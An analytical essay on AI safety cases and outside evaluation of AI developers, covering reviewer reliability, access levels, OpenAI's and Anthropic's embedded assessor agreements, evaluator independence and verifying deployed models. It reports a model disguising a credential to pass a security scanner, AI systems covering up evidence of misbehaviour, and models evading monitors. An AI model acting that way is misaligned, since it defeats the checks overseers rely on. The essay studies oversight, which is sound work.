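An older criticism is that a safety case invites confirmation bias, because its writers set out to show that a system is safe. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, has argued that engineers should instead look for ways a system could be unsafe.

In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire and exploded over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review (2009) found that the aircraft's safety case had missed the danger. The people who prepared it treated the work largely as paperwork and assumed the aircraft was safe because the type had flown for more than 30 years. An AI developer with a popular product and no known disasters could make the same assumption.

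Engineers sometimes call the result "paper safety". Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research has a related objection to safety cases for AI. According to Feakins and colleagues, he thinks safety cases make people reason worse and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. Feakins and colleagues reply that the purpose of a safety case is to collect evidence about risks throughout development, and that his criticism applies to cases that developers write only at the end.

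This answers part of the objection. A developer that starts early has more chances to find a problem while it can still change the design. But it may also have more time to become attached to the conclusion, and its staff may know that an unfavourable finding would delay a release.

One proposed remedy is a risk case, an opposing document that argues the system is dangerous. Feakins and colleagues object that engineers originally proposed risk cases as a replacement for safety cases, and that authorities including Britain's Ministry of Defence considered and rejected them. That history is a reason to be careful with the format, but it doesn't count against having a well-resourced team look for the strongest objections, which a developer could do within an ordinary safety case.

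Developers can also test their reviewers. If reviewers approve 95 per cent of sound safety cases and 80 per cent of flawed ones, their approval multiplies the odds that a case is sound by only about 1.2. If they approve just 10 per cent of the flawed ones, approval multiplies the odds by 9.5. A developer could estimate both rates by having experts prepare realistic cases, some with serious planted mistakes, and giving them to reviewers who don't know which are which.

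## Whether outsiders can check the evidence

A hospital that buys an AI assistant can test its own pharmacists, but it can't see how the developer trained the model or what the developer's monitors recorded. It has to rely on the developer's account for that part of its safety case.

How much a customer should trust a developer's summary of its tests depends on what the developer would have said if the results had been bad. Suppose the developer holds test results that multiply the odds that its model is safe by 100. If it would publish the same reassuring summary for 95 per cent of safe models and 60 per cent of unsafe ones, a customer who sees only the summary should raise those odds by a factor of about 1.6, and so may not be justified in sharing the developer's confidence.

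### What each level of access can show

Outsiders can close part of this gap by examining the evidence themselves, but what they can check depends on what the developer lets them see.

| What the outsider can examine | What the outsider can check | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs only | Whether a fault exists, and an upper bound on the harm rate for the outsider's own prompts | Whether the model recognised the tests |
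| Safety documents | Whether the developer's conclusions follow from its stated evidence | Whether that evidence is accurate and complete |
| Internal signals, such as reasoning, activations and monitor alerts | How often the monitors catch planted misbehaviour | Whether training taught the model to avoid the monitors |
| Weights | How a model with a planted fault compares, and what happens when researchers suppress a concept | What the training rewarded |
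| Training records | Whether training rewarded the fault, and how many earlier versions failed an audit | Anything the developer didn't record |

Outsiders can find weaknesses in a developer's evidence by reading its documents, without running the model. METR (2026), for example, reviewed the part of Anthropic's February risk report about AI speeding up AI research. In the first version of its review, METR judged that the report didn't adequately support its conclusion, partly because a staff survey on the use of models had too small a sample and poorly framed questions.

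A reviewer of documents has to take many facts on trust. In 2025, METR reviewed an earlier Anthropic report on sabotage and asked the company to complete a checklist confirming the assumptions that mattered most to the report's argument. METR couldn't publish the answers, so readers had to trust both organisations.

Access also helps little if outsiders don't have time to examine the evidence. After the Hugging Face incident, two METR researchers and one from another nonprofit had a total of six days at OpenAI, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). They had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than a human researcher's.

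### OpenAI's four assessors

On 16 November 2026, OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations for embedded assessments, in which outside researchers work with a company's internal systems. The first assessments focus on alignment and on safeguards during training and internal use, so they will provide little evidence about misuse by the public.

Apollo Research has the broadest assignment. Six of its staff will spend four months inside OpenAI, studying whether models could covertly work against their developers' intentions and whether the safeguards would detect this. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that they will see relevant code, datasets, rewards and reasoning from training, and can send prompts to intermediate versions of models. The agreement limits them to particular claims, models and periods.

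METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date, including failures that the company's own tests and monitors missed. It can set its own priorities within that run, sample outputs from different stages and read the monitoring records. The two organisations have also provisionally agreed on a broader assessment of OpenAI's monitors.

Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, has six weeks to examine the quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests. According to thezvi, it can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Both sides plan about eight more weeks of work in early 2027, which would also cover how test results affect decisions to release a model. That would be valuable, because even good tests protect people only if the company acts on the results.

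Goodfire, an interpretability company, will analyse the internals of models during training. It will publish some of what it learns, but OpenAI says its own researchers are the main audience. thezvi thinks this looks a lot like contract work. The work may well make OpenAI's models safer, but it gives the public less reason for confidence than an assessment written for outsiders would.

### What Apollo's four claims require

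Apollo will assess four claims, and each needs a different kind of evidence.

To check the claim that training did not incentivise subversion, Apollo needs the training records to find out whether models ever earned a higher reward by deceiving someone or evading oversight. It can't read them all. If it examined 3,000 randomly chosen training episodes and found no such reward, the rule of three would put the upper bound on the rate of such episodes at one in 1,000, so a run of ten million episodes could still contain 10,000 that rewarded subversion.

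*Strong evaluations and red teaming do not elicit subversion.* Apollo can check this with its own tests if it has access to the models and enough computing power. It would also need a positive control to show that its tests can detect subversion, and a way to handle models that recognise a test. Even then, the result would cover only behaviour in tests.

The claim that models have not attempted subversion during internal use is about past behaviour, so Apollo needs records of real use to check it. These must include a random sample of activity that OpenAI's monitors didn't flag, and Apollo needs some assurance that the records are intact. In October, METR warned that AI systems are starting to cover up evidence of misbehaviour, and recommended protecting the tools that record their activity as critical security infrastructure.

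The claim also needs a precise definition of subversion. During internal use, OpenAI's long-running model disguised a credential to get past a security scanner, but it told the user what it was doing. This counts as subversion only if the definition includes attempts that aren't secret.

Past behaviour can't establish that the reasoning behind subversion would be detectable, because that is a claim about what would happen if a model tried it. The best evidence would come from training some models to subvert oversight and measuring how often the monitors catch them. Apollo would also have to check that training hadn't taught models to keep bad intentions out of their reasoning.

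If this last claim is false, clean records of internal use are much weaker evidence that no model attempted subversion.

Apollo plans one report on training incentives and another on the remaining three claims, and says it will list the questions it couldn't assess. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but can't ask it to remove a finding just because it is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what employees say only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm a statement, Apollo can say so.

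### The dispute over employee-level access

In September, Sam Altman promised evaluators "employee-like access", but critics say the November agreements fall well short of that. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, says that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two seem to be allowed to talk to employees, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). If an unapproved OpenAI employee approaches Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation.

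Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently fired also regard the agreements as a retreat. One of them, Tomek Korbak, was its technical contact for outside evaluators investigating the Hugging Face attack. He argues that embedded auditing works only if auditors get an employee's access instead of being hired for a specific job. Another, Mikita Balesni, recalls evaluators negotiating for small improvements in access and asking colleagues why this was necessary after Altman's promise. According to thezvi, OpenAI said it fired the three for improperly sharing information during an outside safety collaboration. The firings give them a personal stake in the dispute, but they also know from experience how such collaborations work.

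OpenAI replies that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors over time. It says its protocols balance access against security and confidentiality, and assessors can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the approved list. Lama Ahmad, who leads the company's work on outside assurance, says the assessors have deep access to the tools and models that matter most for the claims they are checking.

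The access that assessors need depends on the claim they are checking, so both sides have a point. An assessor can check what a training run rewarded without reading staff messages. But an assessor would learn a lot from those messages about whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules, and thezvi points out that none of the four assessments covers rule-following. Employees can also mention problems that an assessor wouldn't have thought to ask about, and assessors limited to agreed questions are less likely to learn of them.

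OpenAI admits that METR's assignment is narrower than the broad survey of misalignment METR had proposed. Even if METR did excellent work, a report that found no problems in one training run would be weak evidence about the others.

### Anthropic's arrangement and the right to publish

Anthropic has gone further with one evaluator, METR. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. The six can't see customer data, legally privileged information or details of model architecture. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reports that Anthropic also encourages its staff to share information with them as they would with colleagues working on alignment.

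Anthropic can't veto METR's findings. It can require narrowly defined redactions, but METR can publicly object to them without revealing what they cover. Other evaluators have weaker rights. SecureBio, which is reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of Anthropic's August risk report, is in the lowest of three tiers and needs the company's approval to publish.

An evaluator's right to publish affects how much the public can learn when no damaging report appears. Suppose an evaluator would find a serious fault in 80 per cent of unsafe models and in no safe ones. If it can publish freely, the absence of a damaging report divides the odds that the model is unsafe by five. If the company quietly blocks half of the damaging reports, none will appear for 60 per cent of unsafe models, and the absence of one divides the odds by only 1.7. If the evaluator could announce that the company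 had blocked a report, the absence of both a damaging report and an announcement would again divide the odds by five.

An earlier pilot at OpenAI lacked this protection. From 21 July to 11 August 2026, one researcher from METR and one from Redwood Research tested the company's internal monitoring and found several new vulnerabilities. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that OpenAI received 61 pages of findings and the public got a broad summary. The evaluators couldn't disclose what OpenAI had redacted. OpenAI says it has fixed all the vulnerabilities affecting its production safeguards, but the evaluators haven't verified this.

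Good access doesn't guarantee that the public will see the evidence either. METR spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing staff. In a report published on 5 November, it estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' abilities about twice as fast as before, with a plausible range from 1.3 to 3 times. But Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful, so the public has to rely on METR's judgement more than it should.

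Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepts that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. He argues that publishing the causes of the speed-up would help other developers go faster and so increase the risks that worry METR, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). That is a serious reason for secrecy, but it is also convenient for a company with trade secrets to protect. (McCandlish says this work was separate from the company's embedded evaluations.)

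### Whether the evaluators are independent

An outsider's report is less credible if the outsider has a reason to please the developer. In September, Anthropic announced a partnership on embedded evaluation with Accenture, a consulting firm that also promotes Anthropic's products to businesses. Anthropic will pay Accenture directly for the evaluation work, though it says the money should eventually come from pooled or government sources.

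On the day of the announcement, more than 100 AI researchers published a letter calling for embedded evaluators to be "meaningfully independent". The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* quotes the letter's minimum conditions, which include having no other significant business with leading AI companies, a condition Accenture appears not to meet.

METR takes no payment from AI companies, but it uses their models without paying for all the computing power. It has disclosed that this and its access to unreleased models give it an incentive to stay on good terms with the companies, and that some of its staff have close personal relationships with people who work at them. Such ties are hard to avoid in a field that, according to NPR, consists of only a few dozen organisations worldwide. Disclosing them helps readers judge a report, but it doesn't remove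 the incentive.

### Whether the tested model is the one people use

Even a fully independent evaluator may have tested a different model from the one customers get. OpenAI has supported outside tests on early versions of its models since GPT-4. In a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), the company said that assessors of its o3 model also received the final candidates for launch. These are closer to the released model than early versions are, but customers still can't tell whether the model they use today is one of them.

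Tang (2026), in *Safety Cases We Can Check — Together!*, proposes three steps that would let outsiders find out:

1. The developer publishes a hash of each deployed version as part of its name. A hash is a short code calculated from a file, and changing even one number in the file would almost certainly change the code.
2. The developer runs its safety tests in a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a computer that can certify which program it ran. The environment keeps complete transcripts that nobody can alter.
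3. The developer puts an identical copy of the deployed version in escrow and commits in advance to a release date or condition, such as public models having overtaken it on every tracked risk.

Once the copy becomes public, anyone can calculate its hash and repeat the tests. Repeating them exactly requires software that always gives the same answer to the same input, so the developer would have to use it from the start. A hospital could save some of its assistant's answers and later check whether the released copy produces them too. Before the release, the developer could use zero-knowledge proofs to show which model produced an answer without revealing the model's weights.

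The proposal would make it much harder to test one model and sell another, but a matching hash doesn't mean the tests were adequate. The hash would also have to cover the filters and standing instructions as well as the weights, since a change in either can make the system more dangerous. A complete transcript of the published tests wouldn't reveal earlier versions that failed them, unless the developer had to record every run.

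### What developers have to allow

Most of this access depends on the developers' consent. On 29 September 2026, executives of six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed a voluntary White House accord promising to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator". OpenAI presents its November assessments as support for this commitment, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

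Illinois will require audits from 2028. The EU's AI Act recommends but doesn't require outside evaluators. However, Article 92 allows the European Commission to evaluate a general-purpose model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. The Commission can request access to the model, including its source code, and can fine a developer that doesn't provide it.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs the AI Futures Project, told NPR that companies can almost dictate terms to evaluators because they hold all the bargaining power. He wants laws to require evaluations and specify how extensive they must be. If a law only required an evaluation, a company could comply by giving an auditor four days and a list of approved questions.
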